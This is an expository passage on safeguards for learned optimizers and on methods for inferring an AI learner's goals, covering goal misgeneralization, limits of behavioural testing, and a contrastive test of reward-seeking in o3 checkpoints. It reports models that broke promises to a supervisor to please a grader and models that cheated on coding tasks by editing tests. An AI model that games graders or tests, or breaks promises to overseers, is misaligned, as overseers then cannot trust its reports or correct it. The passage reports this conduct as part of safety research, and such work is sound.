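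Learned optimizers for neural networks can fail in the same way. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) meta-trained an LSTM optimizer on 100-step runs of training a digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons. In longer runs on the same kind of network, it was faster than gradient descent at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. On a convolutional network trained on the same digits, it diverged very quickly.

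Newer optimizers such as Celo2 can generalise much further, but one successful run doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed. Learned rules still fail under new conditions, as DiscoRL's rule did on *Breakout* in Gaspard's 2026 test.

### Convexity, smoothness and convergence

Most of the available guarantees apply only to certain kinds of loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It can have several minima, but they all have the same value, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at one that is worse than the others. A function is strongly convex, with constant μ, if subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖² from it leaves a convex function. It curves upwards by at least μ everywhere and has exactly one minimum.

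A function is L-smooth if its gradient never changes more than L times as fast as x does:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖.

For f(x) = ½cx² with positive c, both L and μ equal c. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηc at every step, so it reaches the minimum only if η is below 2/L. An older learned method that also diverged in Sambharya and colleagues' test used step sizes that were nearly all above this limit.

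A sequence converges to a minimum if, for any distance you choose, it eventually comes within that distance of the minimum and stays there. This definition sets no limit on how many steps that takes.

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, gives different weights with the same loss, but the average of the two sets of weights usually has a higher loss.

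### A test and a trusted step

Heaton, Chen and colleagues proposed a safeguard for convex problems in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020, published at AAAI in 2023). At each step, the learned optimizer proposes a new point. If the point passes a test, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise, it takes a step of a trusted fallback algorithm.

Suppose the loss is f(x) = ½x² and the run starts at x = 4. The fallback is gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, which halves x at each step. The test requires |x| to shrink by at least a tenth, so at x = 4 it accepts any proposal from −3.6 to 3.6.

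- If the learned optimizer proposes −6, the proposal fails and the fallback moves x to 2.
- If it proposes 0.1, the proposal passes and x moves to 0.1, much closer to the minimum than the fallback would have gone.

Whichever happens, |x| is at most 0.9 times its previous value, so after k steps it is at most 4 × 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 by step 57. The proof uses only the test and the fallback, so the run would converge even if the network were applying momentum, using a mechanism nobody has identified, or producing random numbers.

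However, a safeguarded run can be slower than the fallback alone. A network that always proposed 0.9x would pass every test but take 57 steps to get below 0.01, while the fallback would take nine.

In a real problem nobody knows the distance to the minimum, so the test cannot use it. Heaton and colleagues instead measure how far the trusted update T would move the proposed point y. This distance, the residual, is zero at a minimum. Their test is

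‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ α·R,

where α is a constant below 1 and R is a reference value that starts as the residual of the first point. In the example T(y) = y/2, so R starts at 2. With α = 0.9 the limit is 1.8. The proposal −6 has a residual of 3 and fails, while 0.1 has a residual of 0.05 and passes.

R then follows the residuals of accepted points, with some delay. One of the paper's five update methods is a moving average. If the latest residual has a weight of 0.25, accepting 0.1 changes R from 2 to 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 2 ≈ 1.51. The next proposal can be as far out as 2.72, even though x is now only 0.1. Heaton and colleagues allow this because some good learned optimizers get worse for a few steps before reaching a better final result.

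Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The problem has at least one solution, and the solutions are exactly the fixed points of T.
- T is "averaged", meaning that it mixes staying in place with a map that never increases the distance between two points. For a convex, L-smooth loss, a gradient step with a size below 2/L qualifies.
- The residual grows without limit as x moves far away.
- If proposals pass the test infinitely often, R shrinks to zero.

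Under these assumptions, the distance from the current point to the nearest solution shrinks to zero. The proof considers two cases. If only finitely many proposals pass, the algorithm eventually takes only fallback steps, and a classic theorem shows that these converge. If infinitely many pass, R shrinks to zero, which forces the accepted points towards the solutions. Fallback steps in between cannot undo this progress, because T never moves a point further from a solution.

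The researchers tested the safeguard on sparse coding with signals that had twice as many nonzero entries as the training signals, and with larger values in those entries. The learned optimizer diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, using the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On non-negative least squares, the learned optimizer handled the unfamiliar data and never needed the fallback.

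These optimizers had only a fixed number of learned steps, such as 20 for an image denoiser. After that, the algorithm took only fallback steps. The learned steps sped up the runs, but convergence in the limit came entirely from the trusted algorithm.

### Comparing losses instead of residuals

The safeguard that Vítků and colleagues designed for neural networks uses a simpler test. It computes the loss at the points proposed by the learned optimizer and the fallback, and moves to the point with the lower loss. The table compares the two tests in the example at x = 4, where the fallback would move to 2.

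| Proposal | Residual test | Loss test |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Fails | Fails |
| 3.5 | Passes | Fails |
| −3 | Passes | Fails |
| 1.5 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1 | Passes | Passes |

The loss test is also faster, because the residual test needs an extra gradient at the point the learned optimizer proposes, which it can't compute until that point is known.

The convergence theorem assumes a loss that is strongly convex and L-smooth. The fallback is either gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. For SGD, the estimates must be right on average and have limited variance, and the step size must fall in proportion to 1/(i₀ + i), where i is the step number and i₀ is a constant.

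For gradient descent, the argument starts from a standard fact about smooth functions. One step lowers the loss by at least

η·(1 − ηL/2)·‖∇f(x)‖².

The algorithm accepts a learned step only if it lowers the loss even further, so the minimum reduction holds for every step. In the example, where η = 0.5 and L = 1, this minimum is 0.375 times the squared slope. At x = 4 it is 0.375 × 16 = 6, which is exactly how much the fallback lowers the loss, from 8 to 2. When the loss is strongly convex, each step also removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the minimum loss (three quarters in the example), so the gap shrinks to zero. The published proof inverts a factor of 2μ at this point, but the corrected version still proves convergence.

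Part of the argument works without convexity. If a run starts with a loss of 8 and the loss can't go below zero, at most 21 steps can begin where the slope is 1 or more, since each of these lowers the loss by at least 0.375. The same reasoning applies to any smaller slope, so the gradient must shrink to zero. Vítků and colleagues remark that the algorithm converges to a local minimum in the non-convex case. The argument here supports a weaker conclusion, since the gradient is also zero at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

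Their experiments with neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The losses are not strongly convex, and the step size falls faster than the theorem specifies, with a power of 1.5 instead of 1. Perhaps most importantly, the algorithm only estimates the losses it compares. It runs each optimizer for 10 steps, then measures each one's average loss on the same 10 new batches of 128 examples. The 10 steps give the learned optimizer time to recover from its usual initial rise in loss.

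The safeguard still worked well in most of these experiments. When the learned optimizer diverged on convolutional networks, the algorithm switched to SGD and did about as well as SGD alone. On a dataset of two interlocking spirals, switching between the two optimizers gave a lower loss after 50,000 steps than either alone. Runs with the residual test diverged on convolutional networks, and a search over the test's settings did not help. Heaton and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only convex problems.

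The loss test sometimes failed late in a run. On one simple dataset, the loss began to rise after about 20,000 steps. The two candidates had become so similar that random differences between batches often determined which one was selected, and the algorithm accepted too many bad proposals. Vítků and colleagues later fixed this by increasing both the number of steps and the number of batches from 10 to 2,000. The theorem assumes exact comparisons, so an inspector relying on it would have to check that the estimation error stayed smaller than the difference in loss.

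### Restricting the form of the update

Another approach is to allow only learned updates that are safe by design, so no test is needed. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, describe a medical image reconstruction method whose learned updates must always point downhill. LPO's guarantee in reinforcement learning also comes from restricting the learned function.

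In a simple learned optimizer, a network predicts only the starting point and gradient descent does the rest. The run therefore converges if gradient descent converges from every starting point. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, tried this approach on strongly convex quadratic problems with 20 variables. Gradient descent took 529 steps to bring the residual below 0.001 on 80 per cent of the problems when it started from zero, and 173 when it started from the predicted points.

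Sucker and Ochs argue that restrictions of this kind eventually make a learned optimizer perform much like a hand-designed one. The learned start fits this description, since it saved about 350 steps but after that the run could go no faster than gradient descent.

### Statistical guarantees for unseen problems

Statistical guarantees do not restrict the form of the update, but they are probabilistic. Sambharya and Stellato count a run as a failure if its error is above a chosen threshold after a fixed number of steps. They use the failure rate on N training problems to bound the failure rate on new ones.

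Their method learns a distribution of weights, P, and draws the optimizer's weights from it at random. In its basic form, the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

kl(q‖p) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + log(N/δ)]/N.

Here q is the average failure rate on the training problems and p is the rate on new ones. P₀ is a distribution of weights chosen before seeing the training problems, and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from P₀. On the left, kl(q‖p) is the KL divergence between flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p.

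Suppose that N is 1,000, δ is 0.01 and no training problem fails. The left side is then −log(1 − p). If training has not moved the weights, KL(P‖P₀) is 0 and the failure rate on new problems is at most 1.1 per cent. This limit rises to 10.6 per cent if KL(P‖P₀) is 100, and to 64 per cent if it is 1,000. Training tends to move the weights further from P₀ in optimizers that have many of them, so their guarantees are usually weaker.

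The table shows this for sparse coding after 10 steps. LISTA, ALISTA, TiLISTA and GLISTA are learned versions of ISTA, a standard algorithm. The errors are in decibels relative to the size of the true signal, and lower is better. The guarantees come from 50,000 training problems and the measurements from 1,000 new ones.

| Optimizer | Learned numbers | Median error, measured | Median error, guaranteed |
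|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | None | −0.39 | Not given |
| LISTA | About 3.9 million | −1.98 | −1 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −33.50 | −31 |
| TiLISTA | About 131,000 | −36.08 | −34 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −43.62 | −42 |

At −42 decibels, the squared error is about 0.006 per cent of the squared size of the signal. The guarantee's main assumption is that the training problems and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. It would therefore not cover Sambharya and colleagues' test with larger signals. Nor would it cover a robot that solves a sequence of related problems, because those problems are not independent.

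Sucker and Ochs limit how often a learned optimizer fails to converge at all, including on losses that are neither convex nor smooth. No one can observe convergence directly, because it depends on what happens after any finite number of steps. They therefore rely on three conditions that together imply it:

- every step lowers the loss by at least a constant times the squared length of the step;
- the gradient after each step is at most a constant times the length of the step;
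- the sequence of points stays within some finite region.

For a broad class of continuous losses, including most used in practice, a sequence that meets all three conditions converges to a critical point. For a smooth loss, this is a point where the gradient is zero. The first condition alone is not enough. On the loss ½x², an optimizer that moves from 4 to 3, then to 2.5, 2.25 and so on lowers the loss at every step but converges to 2, where the slope is also 2. The second condition rules this out because the steps shrink to zero while the slope does not.

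The theorem uses the share of training problems that meet the conditions to set a lower bound on the share of new problems on which the optimizer converges. This bound was about 75 per cent for quadratic problems with 200 variables and about 92 per cent for training 351-parameter networks to fit noisy curves. In both experiments, the learned optimizer was faster than the hand-designed baseline.

These percentages come from checking only the first condition. Sucker and Ochs observed each quadratic run for 500 steps, and in any finite run some constant is always large enough to satisfy the second condition, so they did not check it. A run could therefore pass even if, like the sequence above, it was approaching a point that is not a minimum. This did not seem to happen on the quadratic problems, where they could check the final loss and found that more runs had converged than the theorem guaranteed.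 They could not check this for the networks, and they acknowledge that observing part of a run only approximates the theorem.

### Certificates for the worst case

Sambharya and colleagues' 2025 paper also offers a remedy for the failures it reports. Their certificate covers every problem in a stated set, after a stated number of steps. It has the form

(loss after K steps) − (minimum loss) ≤ γ·‖starting point − solution‖²,

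and the aim is to find the smallest γ that is valid for the whole set.

This can be done by hand for the losses ½cx², where c can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an optimizer has learned to take a step of size 2.9 and then one of size 1.1. After both steps, x is (1 − 2.9c)(1 − 1.1c) times its starting value. Over all c in this range, the final loss is at most about 0.021 times the square of that starting value. For two ordinary steps of size 1, the worst case is about 0.041 times the square.

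The first of these steps would be dangerous by itself, since 2.9 is above the limit of 2/L = 2. With c = 1, it moves x from 4 to −7.6, and the safeguards described earlier would reject it. The certificate allows the step because it covers both steps together, and the second brings x back to 0.76.

For general convex functions, the researchers find γ using performance estimation. This method replaces the unknown function with its values and gradients at the points the algorithm visits, along with inequalities that any function of the stated type must satisfy. A computer then searches for the worst case these inequalities allow. The size of this calculation depends on the number of steps but not the number of variables. The researchers also penalise large values of γ during training, so the optimizer learns steps that they can certify.

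For sparse coding, the certified optimizer has a γ of 0.100 after 30 steps, which holds for any possible set of measurements. Nesterov's method has a better worst case, with a γ of 0.010, but the certified optimizer was faster on typical problems. It took 29 steps on average to get within 0.0001 of the minimum loss, compared with 60 for Nesterov's method. The uncertified version took 22 but has no finite γ. On the larger signals that made the uncertified version diverge, after 30 steps the certified one was about six times closer to the minimum loss than Nesterov's method.

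The certificate requires a convex problem and a known upper limit on its curvature. In an experiment with logistic regression, a simple classification method, the researchers took this limit from their training datasets, so the certificate does not cover a new dataset with higher curvature. The certificate also covers only a fixed schedule of step sizes and momentum values. A network that computes each step from the gradients it has received, as the LSTM optimizer does, would need a different analysis.

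### Which minimum the optimizer reaches

A convergence proof shows that the optimizer will solve the problem it receives. If the problem has several solutions, the one reached may still depend on the optimizer.

Suppose a model predicts w₁·a + w₂·b from two inputs, a and b, with both weights restricted to values between 0 and 1. In the training data, a and b are always equal, and the correct answer is their shared value. Any weights that add up to 1 then have zero loss. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and approaches (0.5, 0.5). If a learned optimizer proposes either (0, 1) or (1, 0), the proposal passes Heaton and colleagues' test because its residual is zero. The problem meets all the assumptions of their theorem, but these two proposals give models that make different predictions whenever a and b differ. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model with weights (0,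 1) predicts 0, and the model with weights (1, 0) predicts 1.

The theorem of Vítků and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by assuming strong convexity, which leaves only one minimum. A neural network's loss typically has many, and networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on new inputs. An optimizer could consistently favour one kind of network and still pass every test. For example, if a were the real payout of a slot machine and b the reward signal an agent receives, the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would affect what the agent learned to value.

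Sambharya and Stellato's method can go further because it works with any computable measure of failure, including measures of what the trained network does. In one experiment, a network with learned initial weights had to fit a sine curve from five points. After 10 steps of gradient descent, the researchers could guarantee, with high probability, that the network's whole curve would be within 1 of the true one for 87 per cent of new tasks. A network pretrained without this kind of meta-learning achieved this for about 33 per cent. A similar guarantee could bound how often trained agents break a rule, if someone can state the rule, measure violations and draw new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

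## Evidence about which goals a learner has acquired

A statistical guarantee covers only the failures that someone has defined. Knowing an agent's goals, if it has any, helps predict what it will do in other situations.

### Why training might produce a learned objective

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks push the outer loop towards systems that search for good actions themselves. In their toy model, training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, and the environment has N versions that each need a completely different policy. A system that does x bits of search while it runs costs f(x) to find. The rest of the budget goes into tuning behaviour for each version separately, so each version receives a total of

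(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose x bits of search take f(x) = 20x bits of tuning, drawn equally from every version of the task. With 10 versions, each bit of search takes 2 bits of tuning from each version and adds only 1, so stored habits work better. With 1,000 versions, it takes only 0.02 bits from each and still adds 1, so search works better. Meta-training distributions are varied by design, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought RL² and similar work came closest to producing learned optimizers of this kind.

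A general method of searching for paths also takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that favours simple solutions might produce a learner that searches even with only one maze.

The outer loop scores only a system's behaviour, so it never directly scores any objective the system may acquire. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective counts only the light. A system whose objective is light and one whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Training may favour the second system, because it doesn't have to learn that the button turns on the lamp.

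Hubinger and colleagues offered this argument as theory and also gave reasons to doubt it. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours stored habits. Evolution produced plants, which respond to their surroundings without trying to achieve anything. The toy model also assumes that the N versions have nothing in common. If some habits work in many versions, the case for search is weaker. An inspector therefore has to consider that a learner may have no objective at all.

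### Goals fixed by training and goals acquired later

Training could put a complete objective into a system's weights, or, as Hubinger and colleagues describe, it could produce an objective that points to information the system gathers while running. For example, a robot's objective could always be "fetch whatever the person points at", even though it learned only a moment ago which cup to fetch. RoboTTT's choice of circuit fits the second possibility. In a memory-based learner, the slow weights would hold the fixed objective and the changing state would hold its current target.

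A learner's behaviour can also change during its lifetime while its goal stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and stops once it learns that the dirt only moves elsewhere. To show that a learner has acquired a new goal, an experiment has to rule out that the learner has found a new way to pursue its old one.

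### Reward beside a green door

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a green door and a red one. A coin that gives reward always lies beside the green door, and the agent goes there 95 per cent of the time. It might be seeking coins or green doors. Both explanations predict the same 95 per cent, so each trip to the green door multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds stay the same however many trips we observe.

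Now an inspector puts the coin beside the red door, in plain view. An agent that seeks coins should go to the red door 95 per cent of the time, and one that seeks green doors should go to the green door just as often. One trip to the green door favours the green-door explanation by 19 to 1, and three trips favour it by 6,859 to 1.

This test does not rule out other explanations. If the green door was always on the left, the agent may have a habit of turning left, which the inspector can check by swapping the doors. The agent may also fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. If the agent has a memory, the inspector can wipe it and repeat the test to find out whether the preference came from training or from the current lifetime.

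| Explanation | Coin moved to the red door | Same test with the memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Training fixed a goal of getting coins | Red | Red |
| Training fixed a goal of reaching green doors | Green | Green |
| The agent acquired a goal of reaching green doors in this lifetime | Green, even after many trips | No preference for green |
| The agent seeks coins but trusts its memory of where they were | Green at first, then red | Red |

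The last two explanations predict the same first choice, so the inspector has to continue the test for long enough to tell them apart.

### What behaviour cannot settle

These predictions assume that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, relies on similar assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without such assumptions, an agent's reward function can't be inferred from its behaviour, even if we favour simpler explanations.

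Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears when an observer sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments. But if the agent may be irrational, even complete knowledge of its policy does not determine its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π.

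For an agent that always goes to the green door, these three descriptions all fit:

- it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and going to the green door is worth 1 while everything else is worth 0;
- it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and going to the green door is worth −1 while everything else is worth 0;
- it goes to the green door whatever the rewards are, and everything is worth 0.

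Preferring the simplest description does not solve the problem. Any description that generates the policy must contain about as much information as the policy itself, and these three descriptions add very little to that. A realistic account of an agent's aims and mistakes will probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account also produces a description of almost the same length that fits the behaviour equally well but gives the agent the opposite goal. This part of the argument is only semi-formal because exact lengths depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the planner or the reward that they cannot get from behaviour.

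They were writing about inferring human preferences. With an artificial network, people can also inspect the computation, which may show whether the network compares outcomes or retrieves a stored action. This could rule out the third description, but it would not distinguish between the first two, because maximising a number and minimising its negative are the same calculation.

A more recent result concerns tests that cover only some situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

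- the evaluator observes behaviour on a finite set of histories;
- the system's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested;
- two different hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour on all of those histories, but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test that uses only those histories can then tell the two hypotheses apart, because if both give every action the same probability throughout the test, they also give every possible record of the test the same probability.

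The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption and would succeed even if the system could not detect a test. The theorem also doesn't show that the worrying hypothesis is likely. But it applies naturally to learners with memory, because a 1,000-step test contains none of the histories that a learner will have after a million steps. Hubinger and colleagues include longer runs and additional memories among the differences between training and deployment that a system could detect.

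Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and the agent's observations carry I nats of information about which one it is in. The probability of any action then differs between them by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If I is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it doesn't constrain behaviour at all. Realistic tests are therefore valuable, but this limit is informative only when the agent can hardly tell them from deployment.

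### Game-playing agents that pursued the wrong thing

The best-known experiments on telling apart the goals an agent might have learned used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward.

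In a maze version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, they usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

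The formal definition allows for the possibility that an agent has no goal. It compares how well two mixtures of hypotheses predict the agent's path τ,

Σ P(τ | R)·P(R) and Σ P(τ | d)·P(d),

where the first sum covers reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing and the second covers fixed policies d that pursue nothing. If the first sum is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. One of the fixed policies will always match the agent exactly, so the result depends on how little prior probability that policy receives. This is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

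An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so these experiments need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The 3.63-point difference could come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it isn't clear evidence of a partial preference for coins.

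An agent that clearly fails to seek the coin could still be pursuing any of several other goals. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and further tests favoured moving right. They also found that the part of the network that estimates value had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, so inferring the goal from the value estimates alone would have given the wrong answer.

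The agents did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find them in all positions. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, agents trained with the reward in one corner kept using its location as a guide until the researchers varied that location over quite a large area.

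### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning on language models creates a similar ambiguity. An automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that does what its users or developers want and one that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing the model's beliefs:

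1. They generate about 4,600 documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code. They generate a similar number describing company leaders who prefer double ones.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

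If R is the rate of single quotation marks, the measure is

log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)],

where the grader prefers single marks in the first copy's documents and double marks in the second's. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, never what AI models do, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from the training of o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The copies covered three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The preference clearly grew on short Python problems,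 but results were mixed on some of the more complex tasks.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
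|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing only one fine-tuned copy with the original model would therefore have been misleading.

The researchers checked for false positives in several ways. An early version of the test failed because it described only one party's preferences. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership would want it. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this problem.

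They also tested whether the method could recover objectives they had planted. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing model used one coding style by 81 percentage points.

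The method was less successful with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users without fully reversing this. Changes between two versions of a model are therefore more trustworthy than a single reading. (It is also possible that the planted objective never took hold properly, since other checks showed that this model had learned its objective least well.)

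Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided an independent test with two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing tests.

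A method that works on planted objectives may not work on natural ones, as with planted plasticity rules. Højmark and colleagues warn that their brief fine-tuning probably created surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. The method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a way to avoid being modified.

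Evidence from inside a model can complement such tests. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers used probes and found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which shows that the model uses this representation.

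### Why a world model is easier to recover

An inspector who can choose an agent's goals can learn from the agent's behaviour alone what it knows about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that take a goal as an input and pursue it competently.

Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent has learned this rate, but the inspector does not know it. The inspector gives the agent two ways to succeed: press A now and have the door open at most k times in the next ten pushes, or press B now and have it open more than k times. When k is 2, the door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most k times, so a perfect agent presses B. When k is 3, the chance is 65 per cent, so it presses A. The inspector can infer from the switch between 2 and 3 that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten.

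For a transition with true probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the length of the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with unchanging rules, in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partly observed environments and to agents that sometimes act randomly, if δ is below one half.

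Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method cannot work for agents that optimize only for the next step, because such an agent's policy can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities.

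Richens and colleagues note that planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method each infer one of three things (the environment, the goal and the policy) from the other two. Their method infers the environment, so an inspector must already know the goal to use it. It could perhaps be adapted to the XLand agents, which receive goals as inputs, but an RL² agent has no goal input for an inspector to set. A recovered world model, like the four counts in the bandit, would also be equally useful for opposite goals.

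### Following a goal through a lifetime

None of these experiments tracks a goal as it forms or changes within a lifetime. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory in which a new goal could form. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from different stages of training and changed beliefs by fine-tuning the weights. The work on RoboTTT and the XLand agents comes closer, because their targets could change while the slow weights stayed fixed. But people supplied those targets through a video or a goal input, and the researchers did not track how the internal representation of the target developed.

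The contrastive design could work for a goal that a small memory-based learner picks up by itself. An inspector would start two copies from the same initial state and let one find coins only beside green doors and the other only beside red doors. At several points, the inspector would save both states and give the copies the same test, with a visible coin beside a blue door and none beside the green or red door. If each copy ignores the coin and chooses the door colour that had coins in its own history, the copies have acquired different preferences. Swapping their saved states should then swap their choices.

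To check that familiarity alone does not produce the preference, the inspector could show another pair of copies the same doors equally often, but without coins. The inspector would also have to continue the test until the agents had many chances to discover that the old doors no longer lead to coins, because an agent that learns slowly might return to the green door 50 times while still seeking coins. The inspector could estimate how long an agent should take to give up on a door by measuring how quickly the same agent abandons a slot machine that has stopped paying out.
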